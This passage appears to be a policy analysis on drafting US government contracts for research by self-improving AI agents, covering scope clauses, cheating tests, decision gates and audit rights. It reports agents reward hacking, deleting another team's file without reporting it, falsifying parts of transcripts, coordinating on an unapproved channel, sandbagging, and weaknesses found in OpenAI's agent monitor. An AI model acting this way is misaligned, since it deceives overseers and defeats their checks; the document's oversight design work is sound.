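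The agency should copy the words it wants into the contract. If the contract instead refers to a company's "current" framework, the company can change the scope of its own oversight by revising that framework. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Its policy in March 2025 had a separate threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research, but version 3.4, still listed as current in December 2026, does not. Google's version 3.1 was still its newest in late September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying its Preparedness Framework on September 1, but two weeks earlier *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that a rewrite was under way.

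### How much research GSA's AI clause would reach

The US government now has a standard AI contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, but it would cover very little research on self-improving AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, wrote the clause and narrowed its scope considerably over the seven months before it took effect on October 19, 2026.

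GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was for contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". It would have applied whether the contractor provided AI to the government or only used it to perform the contract, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. The provision on use would have covered a company using agents to do research under a contract. After industry objected, GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). In June, GSA published a revision, which drew more industry comments that summer. Its new title referred to data within large language models, but it still covered contractors "providing or using" such models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

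According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, the October text applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The clause does not apply if the contractor uses the model only in its internal systems, or if the government neither requires nor uses the product's language-model functions and those functions don't process government data.

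The example award would fall outside the clause for several reasons:

- It isn't a GSA contract, so the clause would be absent unless the agency copied it in.
- The agency is buying research results and not a chatbot or an office tool, although a requirement to deliver working agents might change that.
- The agents mostly work on the company's code and published papers, which probably aren't government data.
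- They run on the company's internal systems.

If the agency supplied its own secret test problems, the clause might apply to the experiments that used them. It would then require protecting the test problems, but not checking whether the next version of the agents was harder to control. This isn't a drafting failure, because GSA wrote the clause to protect government data. But an agency shouldn't assume that including the standard AI clause in a contract is enough to address self-improvement.

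### Project, codebase or whole company

After defining the research, the contract has to say where the clauses stop applying. This is hardest when public and private money pay for the same work. Suppose the company keeps all the agents' code in one place and adds $8 million a month of its own to the agency's $2 million, so that the agency pays for 20% of the research.

If the clauses cover only the funded project, the company will readily accept them, because it can pay for the risky experiments itself. The agency would then see no problems and learn little about the agents.

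If the clauses follow the codebase, they cover the agents' code and models wherever the company uses them and whoever pays. That closes the gap, but the coverage can spread indefinitely. If the agents improve a data filter and the company uses it for a commercial model, the clauses also cover that model and whatever it helps to build. Many companies would not accept such a term for $48 million. The term needs to limit which duties apply when the code is reused, and to release systems that no longer contain any of it.

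Covering the whole company would leave the fewest gaps, but an agency is unlikely to negotiate such broad coverage. US civil rights law went through a similar dispute. In *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal student aid brought only a college's financial aid program under the ban on sex discrimination. Congress passed a law in 1988 extending coverage to entire universities, but it generally covered companies more narrowly. An agency that wants to oversee everything a large AI developer does should probably ask Congress for a law instead of seeking that power through one research award.

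Following the codebase is the best of these options for the example award, provided that lighter duties apply to work the agency doesn't fund. The company's parent should also sign the scope clause, because otherwise the company could move the work to a sister firm that hasn't signed it.

### Cloud providers and model suppliers

The company will probably rent computers from a cloud provider, and it may build its agents on another developer's commercial model. The clauses will apply to either supplier only through a flow-down. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA's final clause requires the contractor to pass it on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data. It makes sense to define the flow-down by the work a firm does, because a small subcontractor that retrains the agents matters more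 than a large one that supplies furniture. But GSA counts a firm as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. A cloud provider that hosted only the company's own training runs would not be covered, so the example award needs a flow-down without that condition.

The full set of clauses should apply to anyone who designs, trains, changes or monitors the agents. A cloud provider needs to do much less, mainly keep usage records and preserve them on request. With a commercial model, the main danger is an unannounced update, which may change how the agents behave even though nobody on the project has changed any code. The company should therefore have to use a fixed version of the model or get notice before it changes.

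A large supplier may refuse to sign anything for a customer of this size. The contract can then require the company to choose suppliers whose ordinary terms already provide records and fixed versions. GSA's clause similarly requires contractors to use their best efforts to check and oversee subcontractors. It also requires contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours.

### A scope clause for the example award

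The following draft uses activity to decide whether the clauses apply and capability to decide when extra tests begin:

> (a) A covered system is any AI agent that the company builds under this award, any later version of it, and any other AI system that a covered system has helped to build.
>
> (b) Covered research is any work in which an AI system designs or makes a change to the code, training data, scoring or monitoring of a covered system, whoever pays for the work.
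>
> (c) Paragraph (b) excludes a change that a named employee read in full and approved before its first use. This exclusion does not apply to changes to scoring or monitoring.
>
> (d) For covered research that the company alone funds, it owes only records and incident reports. All other duties apply before any result of that research enters a system that this award pays for.
>
> (e) The extra tests in Attachment B begin when the agency finds that a covered system can do all the work of any team of researchers on this award at comparable cost.
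>
> (f) The company must include these terms in every subcontract for designing, training, changing or monitoring a covered system. It may buy computing and commercial models only from suppliers that keep usage records and give 30 days' notice before changing a model.
>
> (g) The contracting officer must release a system outside this award from coverage once the company shows that the system no longer contains code, data or model weights from covered research.

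**An engineer uses a coding assistant** to fix a memory error in the agents' training script, and reads all 40 lines before running it. Paragraph (c) correctly excludes this, but the company might try to exclude everything by having someone click "approve" without reading the changes. If each change took an hour to read, 500 changes a month would require about three full-time reviewers, so an auditor who found 500 approvals and one part-time reviewer would know that nobody had read them all in full.

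Suppose the agents write a better data filter under the award, and the company uses it to train a commercial model with its own money. That model becomes a covered system because a covered system helped to build it. If agents later modify the model, the company has to keep records and report incidents, but it doesn't need the agency's permission to continue. The company will probably still object, since the model may be worth far more than the award. Paragraph (g) gives the company a way to end this coverage, but removing the filter from the code isn't enough if the model's weights still reflect the filtered data, so the company may have to retrain the model.

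**The agents train a model as an experiment.** Sonnet 5's work on the Opus 4.8 checkpoint was such an experiment. If Sonnet 5 were a covered system, the draft would cover the checkpoint too, even though Sonnet 5 wasn't its ancestor in any ordinary sense. That seems correct if the company later uses the checkpoint, but excessive if the checkpoint was only a test subject. The agents in the example award might train hundreds of small models every month and delete most of them, and the draft would cover every one. Paragraph (a) needs another sentence: "A model that serves only as a test subject becomes a covered system when the company releases it, uses it to do research or uses it to build another model." The experiment itself would still be covered research if it also changed the agents that ran it.

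## Writing evaluations into the contract as deliverables

The scope clause for the example award refers to extra tests in an Attachment B, but the company doesn't owe the agency any particular test until the contract describes one. A promise to "evaluate the agents for safety" is close to worthless, because the company could pick an easy test, run it once and summarize the result in a paragraph. The agency can prevent this by making each test an evaluation deliverable, which the company must hand over with its results and records as part of the paid work. For a test of how often the agents cheat, the entry might read:

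> Deliverable 4: Cheating test. The company must run a frozen version of the agents 1,000 times on tasks that the agency supplies, using the method in Attachment A. It must deliver the scores and full transcripts 30 days before each decision gate. The agency will accept the version if the agents cheat in no more than 12 runs. Only a written notice from the contracting officer counts as acceptance. The next option period cannot begin until the agency has accepted a version.

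The number and due date make a missing test obvious. Without the attached method, the company would decide what counts as cheating, and the figure of 12 prevents arguments about whether 20 would have been acceptable. The last sentence ties the test to money, since an option period is an additional period of work that the government can order at a price agreed in advance.

DARPA's model research contracts put all reports and deliverables into one line item with a price of zero. This keeps the accounting simple but doesn't show how much a missing test is worth. The contracts partly make up for this with a defense clause on technical data, which lets the contracting officer withhold up to 10% of the contract price, or $4.8 million for the example award, until the company delivers acceptable data. A civilian agency would have to write its own version of the clause or price the tests separately.

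### Inspection and acceptance

DARPA's model contracts also include clause 52.246-8, FAR's *Inspection of Research and Development—Cost-Reimbursement* (2001). The clause lets the government test all the work at any practicable time, as long as the testing doesn't unduly delay the company. The company must maintain an inspection system that the government finds acceptable and keep complete records of its inspections.

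The clause is meant for research that mainly aims to deliver something other than designs, drawings or reports. If the example award asked only for reports, the contracting officer would probably use FAR's *Inspection of Research and Development (Short Form)* (1984) instead. The short form is a single paragraph that gives the government a right to inspect and evaluate the work, but it has no terms on accepting, rejecting or correcting that work. The agency should therefore list the agents themselves as a deliverable.

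Even the longer clause needs some changes for this research. Unless the contract provides otherwise, work counts as accepted 90 days after delivery. If the agency's reviewers fell behind, the company could get a version accepted by waiting, while the agents ran 1,500 or more further experiments. The draft above avoids this by requiring written notice. In fairness to the company, the agency should also have a deadline, perhaps 20 working days, after which the company can keep working with the last accepted version at the agency's expense.

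The other problem is who pays for repairs. The government can order the company to correct defective work, but under a cost-reimbursement contract the government normally pays for the correction, though without any extra fee. The company pays only in cases such as fraud or willful misconduct by its managers, or when the fault lies with an employee whom managers had reason to think "habitually careless or unqualified". Because an AI agent isn't an employee, the agency might still have to pay if managers keep using an agent that they know cheats, so the contract should extend the exception for employees to cover AI agents.

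The defense rules surrounding the inspection clause are changing, which is another reason to print the clause in full. DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* replaces the department's text on quality assurance.

### What to measure

The agency should find out how much AI research the agents can do unaided, how often they cheat or do something unsafe, and whether people can still review their work.

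To measure research ability, the agency could reuse the Chen study's scoring on a problem and a benchmark that the agents have never seen, without giving them any human ideas. For a fair comparison, the company's researchers should attempt the same problem with the same number of scored tries. Ready-made tests also exist, including the simplified AI research tasks among the autonomy tests in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute. The research score shouldn't have a pass mark, because the agency is paying for capable agents, but it should help the agency decide when the extra tests in Attachment B begin. The company may prefer a low score, so the agency should count the best result, not the average.

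Cheating has the best public data. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a startup that tests AI models, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The cheating test covers 20 models, and the rates in late 2026 vary enormously:

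| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected number in 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 5 or 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each | 20 or 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% | 70 or 71 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 93 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 254 or 255 |
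| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 314 |

The last column uses 500 because the example award involves at least that many experiments a month. Even with the best model, the agency should expect about one cheat a week. The company's agents would differ from the model they started with, so these figures are only a guide to what a reasonable standard might be.

Measured rates are less precise than they look. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If that is a 95% interval, it is as wide as one from about 140 independent runs. A measured rate of 0.8% on a test of that size doesn't show that the true rate is below 1%.

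Rates from different tests aren't comparable either. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat on its hacking tasks, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model and rates that included 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. These models are older, the tasks are different, and AISI counts attempts as well as successes. A contract that requires "a cheating rate below 2%" doesn't set a standard unless it also specifies how the rate is measured.

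The method could start from AISI's definition of cheating, which is an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that achieves the goal by a shortcut, but it must also specify how to detect cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) contains tests with planted shortcuts, so software can tell automatically whether an agent used one. This leaves the contracting parties little to dispute, but it misses any shortcut that nobody planted. AISI uses a second AI model to read the transcripts, and people to check them. The agency should use both methods. It shouldn't rely on asking the agents, because the models AISI tested described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

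To test whether people can still review the work, the agency could plant errors in a batch of the agents' changes and count how many the company's reviewers find. The Arcadia Impact researchers who misread their agents' logs might have done badly on such a test. But a test with few planted errors proves little. If reviewers find all 20 planted errors, the agency can be 95% confident only that they catch at least 86% of errors like these. If they find 18, that lower bound drops to about 72%.

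### How many runs a standard needs

Suppose the agents cheat in a fraction $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no cheating in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

It therefore takes about 300 runs without cheating to show that the rate is below 1%. An agency might be tempted to write that requirement into the contract.

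However, good systems would usually fail. A system with a true cheating rate of 0.8%, which meets the 1% limit, would get through 300 runs without cheating only 9% of the time ($0.992^{300} \approx 0.09$). To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one cheat in 5,800 runs. No model on Gray Swan's tracker has shown a rate nearly that low.

The agency can do better by running more tests and allowing some failures. In each row below, a system whose true rate is exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

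| Limit | Runs | Cheats allowed | Passes if true rate is 0.1% | Passes if true rate is 0.8% | Passes if true rate is 4.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 0 | 74% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 4 | Over 99% | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 12 | Over 99% | 94% | Under 0.1% |
| 3% | 300 | 3 | Over 99% | 78% | 0.2% |

Going from 300 runs to 1,000 barely improves the chance that a system with a true rate of 0.8% will pass a 1% limit, because the two rates are so close. Such a system would need roughly 14,000 runs to have an 80% chance of passing. A 2% limit with 1,000 runs seems the best choice for the example award. It would reject agents that cheat as often as Fable 5.2 does on Gray Swan's tasks and accept most agents that match Astra. An agency that thought 2% was too dangerous could choose a lower limit, but it should expect to reject some agents whose true rates meet it.

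At the Chen study's rate of $4 an hour, 1,000 four-hour runs would cost $16,000. Having a person spend half an hour on each transcript at $150 an hour would add $75,000. The total of $91,000 is under 1% of six months' funding.

Retests need a rule, because a company that can try again often enough will eventually pass. A system with a true cheating rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 300-run test once, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The inspection clause helps a little, since the company can't resubmit rejected work without disclosing the rejection. A better rule would allow one retest on new tasks and combine both sets of runs, with no more than 28 cheats in the total of 2,000. A system at the 2% limit would have only about a 5% chance of passing overall, while a system with a true rate of 0.8% would almost always pass.

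All of this assumes that the test catches every cheat. If the monitor finds only 80% of them, 300 runs with no detected cheating show that the cheating rate is below 1.25%, rather than below 1%. AISI estimated how much its monitor missed by testing it on cheating that people had already identified. The attached method should require the same check.

### Runs that influence each other

The formula also assumes that the agents learn nothing about one run from another. That would often be false in this research. The agents in the Chen study read a shared leaderboard, and the agents in the example award would probably do something similar.

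*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how cheating starts and spreads. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

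If cheating comes in clusters, 300 runs contain less information than they seem to. A standard approximation for the effective number of runs is:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of agents in a team and $\rho$ is the correlation between teammates, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical behavior). With teams of five and a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs count as only 100 independent runs, and a clean result shows a rate below 3% instead of 1%. Repeating the same task causes a similar problem. If each of 25 tasks produced the same outcome every time, running each one 12 times would be no better than running it once, and the upper bound would be about 11%.

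The obvious fix is to isolate the runs and have someone check the isolation. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, according to Faisal. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes the agents as communicating and collaborating. The company should deliver network logs with the test results so that someone can check whether the runs were isolated.

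Testing agents in isolation has a drawback, because they don't normally work alone. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time alone might cheat far more often next to a teammate that has found a shortcut. The example award therefore needs a separate test for whether cheating spreads. The agency would plant a cheat in the shared record of each of 300 teams and count the teams in which another agent copies it. A count of eight or fewer would show a rate below 5%. Going by Vaid's figures, many current agents would fail this test badly. But the company could still pass by removing the cheat from the record before the other agents read it, which would be a good safety measure.

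### When a new version needs a new test

A test result applies only to the version tested. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. The next change may not be an improvement, particularly if the agents wrote it themselves. Gray Swan's figures are a good reason to test each release separately, which may be why it does so.

The agency can't order 1,000 runs after each of 500 changes a month. It can require the full cheating test after changes that are likely to alter the agents' behavior:

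- The company changes the weights of the agents' main model, or its supplier does.
- Anyone changes the scoring or monitoring of the agents.
- The agents get new tools or permissions, such as internet access.

After smaller changes, such as a new prompt or a new search strategy, a weekly test of 100 runs would be enough to catch a large jump in cheating. If three or more runs involved cheating, the company would have to do the full test. A system that cheats in 0.8% of runs would trigger the full test by chance about 5% of the time, one that cheats in 4.1% would trigger it about 78% of the time, and one that cheats in 14.1% would trigger it almost always. Small changes can add up without any one weekly result looking bad, so the company should also do the full test before every decision gate.

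These evaluations only work if the agency knows which version is running. The company should compute a hash of the weights, code, prompts and tool settings, which is a short digital fingerprint that changes if even one character does. The hash goes into the test report and the log of every experiment. If an experiment's hash doesn't match an accepted version or one awaiting its weekly test, the company has used untested agents. The test code and secret tasks should also be stored where the agents can't read or edit them, because otherwise a self-improving system could raise its score by changing the test.

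### Who should run the tests

The company can test its agents quickly and knows the system best, but it also chooses what to disclose. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied 39 forms that AI vendors had filled in for US local governments, with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data and performance. In 21 of the forms, the vendor gave no performance results, and in 18 of those 21 it named a measure but gave no number. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a buyer cannot interpret.

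These were mostly ordinary government products, not frontier research, and the disclosures were voluntary. Many of the forms were also public, which gave vendors reason to treat them as advertising and worry about what competitors might learn. A confidential deliverable with a fixed method should produce better information. But the study still gives good reason not to let the company describe its safety testing in its own words. Kuehnert and colleagues see such forms as a way to start a conversation, and think outside or hands-on evaluation should follow.

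A government body has less reason to overrate the product. In the United States, the natural candidate is the AI center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It could keep a set of secret tasks and use them across many awards, which a single program office couldn't easily do. But its capacity and priorities depend on the administration, so the contract needs a substitute in case it is unavailable. The government may also be reluctant to publish its methods. Hiscott and colleagues report that the White House chose not to release its framework for evaluating frontier AI. An agency can't easily enforce an acceptance standard that the company hasn't been allowed to read, although it can keep the test questions secret.

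An outside evaluator may have more technical skill than either the agency or the center. It would need access to the AI systems, on terms set in the audit clause, and developers have granted similar access before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit assess agents they used internally. The main concern is conflicts of interest. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself under a written policy, but also sells private tests to AI developers. The agency should choose the evaluator and pay it directly, even though the money would come from the same budget.

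Models that recognize a test weaken all three arrangements, because they may behave well only while they think someone is checking. The news site Forkast describes a test in which the evaluator Apollo checked GPT-5.6 Sol for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In about 70% of the samples where the model tried to work out what the test was measuring, its guess was completely wrong. This is some reassurance that the model is bad at gaming tests, but not that it is unwilling to game them, and a later model may guess better.

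An independent tester doesn't stop agents from behaving differently when they recognize a test, because they respond to the test regardless of who ordered it. Drawing the test tasks from the agents' real work would help by making tests harder to recognize. The agency should also read a random sample of ordinary experiments. If people checked 100 a month and found no cheating in six months, the upper bound on the cheating rate would be 0.5%, assuming the experiments were independent. That figure would be an average over many versions of the system, but a large gap between it and the test results would suggest that the agents can tell tests from ordinary work.

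### Decision gates at months 6, 12 and 18

The example award should begin with a six-month contract worth $12 million, followed by three options of six months and $12 million each. That makes $36 million, or 75% of the award, depend on passing the gates. If a version fails, the agency can decline to order the next period instead of terminating the contract. The company will dislike the uncertainty and may ask for a higher fee. The agency's rights to records also need to survive if it lets an option lapse.

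| Gate | New evidence | Standard | If the agency accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | The company runs the cheating test on isolated agents; its reviewers look for planted errors; agents and researchers attempt the same unseen problems | At most 12 cheats in 1,000 runs; at least 18 of 20 errors found; no pass mark for research ability | Months 7 to 12 begin |
| Month 12 | The same tests on new tasks, plus the test for spread in teams; the government center repeats a sample | The month 6 limits; another agent copies the cheat in at most 8 of 300 teams | Months 13 to 18 begin |
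| Month 18 | An outside evaluator runs all the tests with its own tasks; the agency reports on 600 ordinary experiments since month 12 | The earlier limits; at most 6 cheats in the 600 experiments | Months 19 to 24 begin |

The later gates are harder because the agents should be doing more of the work by then, and because the company needs time to build controls against the spread of cheating. The limit for ordinary experiments again corresponds to a rate below 2%. A system with a true rate of 0.8% would meet this limit about 79% of the time, so if a system narrowly misses it, the agency should read another 600 transcripts before declining to exercise the option.

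If the research test at any gate shows that the agents can do all the work of a team, Attachment B would require the outside evaluator from then on, even before month 18. The company would have to freeze a version about two months before each gate to leave time for the runs, the report and the agency's decision. It could keep developing newer versions during those two months, but those would need their own acceptance before doing covered research in the next period.

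No option follows month 24, so the agency will have less to withhold in the last six months. The contract should make acceptance of the final agents depend on the month 18 tests as well, and hold back enough of the company's fee until then to make passing them worthwhile.

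## Securing audit and access rights

Each decision gate in the example award relies on evidence the company holds, such as transcripts, hashes and network logs. If the agency suspects that a transcript is incomplete, or that the agents are also working on a project the company hasn't disclosed, it needs a right to investigate. Government awards already contain audit rights, but these are mainly for checking how the money was spent.

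### What the standard rules cover

FAR 52.215-2, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Audit and Records-Negotiation* (2020), would be the main audit clause in the example award. It defines records as data of any type, so computer logs can count. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the contracting officer can examine whatever is needed to verify the company's claimed costs and inspect the work sites. These rights last until three years after the final payment, or longer if another contract clause requires it.

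Suppose the company bills for 100,000 GPU-hours in March. An auditor can check that it rented the chips, paid the stated price and used them on this award. The auditor might read some job logs, but only to establish who should pay. This right wouldn't let the auditor rerun the agents or find out whether they had cheated during those hours.

The clause also lets the contracting officer examine the records behind any performance reports the contract requires, so the contract should state that every test report is a performance report. The Comptroller General can interview current employees, but only about transactions related to the contract. The company doesn't have to create or keep records for the Comptroller General that it wouldn't otherwise have. If it normally deletes transcripts after 30 days, they may no longer exist when the Comptroller General asks for them.

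The inspection clause lets the government test the work, but it doesn't list the logs the company must keep or cover the company's other uses of the agents. An agency could borrow wording from *Examination of Records by GSA* (2016), a clause in the Code of Federal Regulations that covers records of contract compliance as well as transactions.

Grant rules give the government broader access to records but less freedom to set how long recipients must keep them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial management* section requires recipients to keep records that document compliance with the award's terms. The government can see any record pertinent to the award for as long as the recipient keeps it, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Records Retention Fact Sheet*. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Record retention requirements* section sets the period at three years from the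 final financial report, and an agency can't impose a different one outside a list of exceptions. If the award is renewed annually, the three years run from each annual report, so a recipient could delete the first year's logs while a long project was still running.

The Pentagon's prototype agreements have the weakest audit rules. Under the U.S. Code, an agreement worth more than $5 million must let the Comptroller General examine the records of everyone who takes part, for up to three years after the final payment. But this requirement doesn't apply to a company that has signed no other agreement with government audit access in the previous year, which could exempt an AI company new to federal work. If the company's only recent federal agreements were other transactions or cooperative agreements, the Comptroller General can see only the types of records that those agreements made available.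 A company that negotiated weak audit terms the first time may benefit from them again. The head of the contracting activity can also waive the requirement in the public interest, after notifying Congress. Even when the requirement applies, it gives the funding agency no access of its own, because the Comptroller General works for Congress and decides whether to examine the records.

### Cost accounting at $48 million

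The federal Cost Accounting Standards govern how contractors assign costs to contracts. They matter for self-improvement research because the contractor has to split a shared computing bill between government and private work, and an auditor can't check the split if the method keeps changing.

The board that writes the standards has proposed applying them to fewer contracts. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update*, basic coverage would start at $35 million instead of $2.5 million. Full coverage, which includes a formal disclosure of accounting practices, would start at $100 million instead of $50 million. The board estimates that raising the threshold for basic coverage would exempt about 60% of the business segments now covered. Comments were due on April 20, 2026.

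At $48 million, the example award would have basic coverage under both the current rules and the proposal, assuming its three options count toward its value. If only the first $12 million counted, the proposal would remove it from coverage. The award is just below the current threshold for full coverage. Including the extra $2.7 million test from the start would have raised it to $50.7 million, enough for full coverage now but far too little under the proposal.

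Subcontractors would see a bigger change. A firm that charged $10 million to retrain the agents would usually have to follow the standards today, but not under the proposal. The agency would keep its audit rights, but could find the firm's accounts harder to compare with the company's. It could address this by requiring both firms to assign every computing job to a project and to use one written method for splitting shared costs.

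### What reviewers found inside OpenAI

METR reviewed OpenAI's systems several times in 2026, with different kinds of access. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and could read the model's raw reasoning. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. The model's capability score therefore depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating, and an agency that received only the score wouldn't have known this.

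The next review examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They could read OpenAI's code, internal documents and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their 61-page internal report estimated how much of the agents' activity the system monitored and assessed whether agents could evade it. They also found several new vulnerabilities, which testing the model from outside would probably have missed because they were in the company's own infrastructure. OpenAI has since said it fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't evaluated that claim, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws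 in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). An agency told of such fixes would want the right to repeat the test.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice as they raised questions about the data, and the visits totaled six days. They learned only on the last visit that a label they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent that had helped to organize hundreds of others. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. An auditor therefore can't fully trust logs that the agents can alter.

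More access doesn't help much if nobody has time to use it. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable".

OpenAI agreed to all of this voluntarily, which affected what the public could read. Its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's June post. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with a contractual right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

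### A technical audit clause

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. That is a good starting point for a contract, but it is designed for investigating an incident. A funder also needs to know how the company uses the agents when nothing has gone wrong. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers audits of the model, the surrounding system and the company's governance. The following draft covers some of each:

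Under the audit clause, the company must record the agents' version, the task, the full transcript, the computing used and every change to code, training data, model weights, scoring or monitoring for each experiment in covered research. The record must show which steps an AI system carried out and name anyone who approved the result. The company must also keep a register of every project in which it uses a covered system, including projects outside the award, and of the system's permissions in each. No AI system may be able to edit or delete these records. On five working days' notice, the agency and its auditor may read the records, run any saved version and interview employees without a manager present. For covered research that the company alone funds, this right covers only the records. The agency may repeat any test after the company reports a fix. If the auditor finds the data incomplete,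 the company must supply the rest and allow another visit.

Paragraph (b) would help an auditor find changes that people approved without reading them properly. If an engineer approved a new scoring rule four minutes after the agents finished testing it, the auditor would know to interview that engineer.

The register in paragraph (c) covers internal use, which the agency might otherwise never hear about. The company could let the agents change its main codebase long before releasing them. Paragraph (g) applies only the scope clause's lighter duties to research that the company funds itself.

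The company should also collect copies of its subcontractors' records every month. A right to request them later may not be enough, as a US funder discovered when a laboratory in Wuhan didn't hand over its notebooks.

The retention periods below run from the final payment. Six years is twice the standard period and matches the usual time limit for contract claims.

| Material | Who may see it | How long the company keeps it |
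|---|---|---|
| Cost records and computing bills | The agency's financial auditors and the Comptroller General | 3 years |
| Transcripts, experiment logs and records of AI and human steps | The agency's technical staff and the outside auditor | 6 years |
| Training data and saved model versions | The outside auditor, on the company's premises; the agency gets the findings | 6 years for versions submitted at a gate or involved in an incident; otherwise until the end of the award |
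| Register of internal use | The agency and the outside auditor | 6 years |
| Interview notes | The outside auditor, who keeps them; the agency gets a summary without names | The auditor keeps them for 6 years |

### The White House accord

Large AI companies have already promised to accept outside audits. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord has four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary. According to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), Trump called it "morally binding", but the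 White House announced no way to enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalized self-regulation, with a vague reference to future laws.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a board committee to meet by then. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that hired an auditor by December 31 would meet its deadline even if the first report didn't arrive until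 2029.

The example contract could require the same report 30 days before a decision gate. The report would go to the agency as well as the company's board, and if the agency didn't receive it, the agency could decline to order the next $12 million of work.

It is also hard to settle whether a company has kept a voluntary promise. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. If that pledge had been a term of a government contract, the contracting officer could have ruled on whether OpenAI had kept it, and OpenAI could have appealed.

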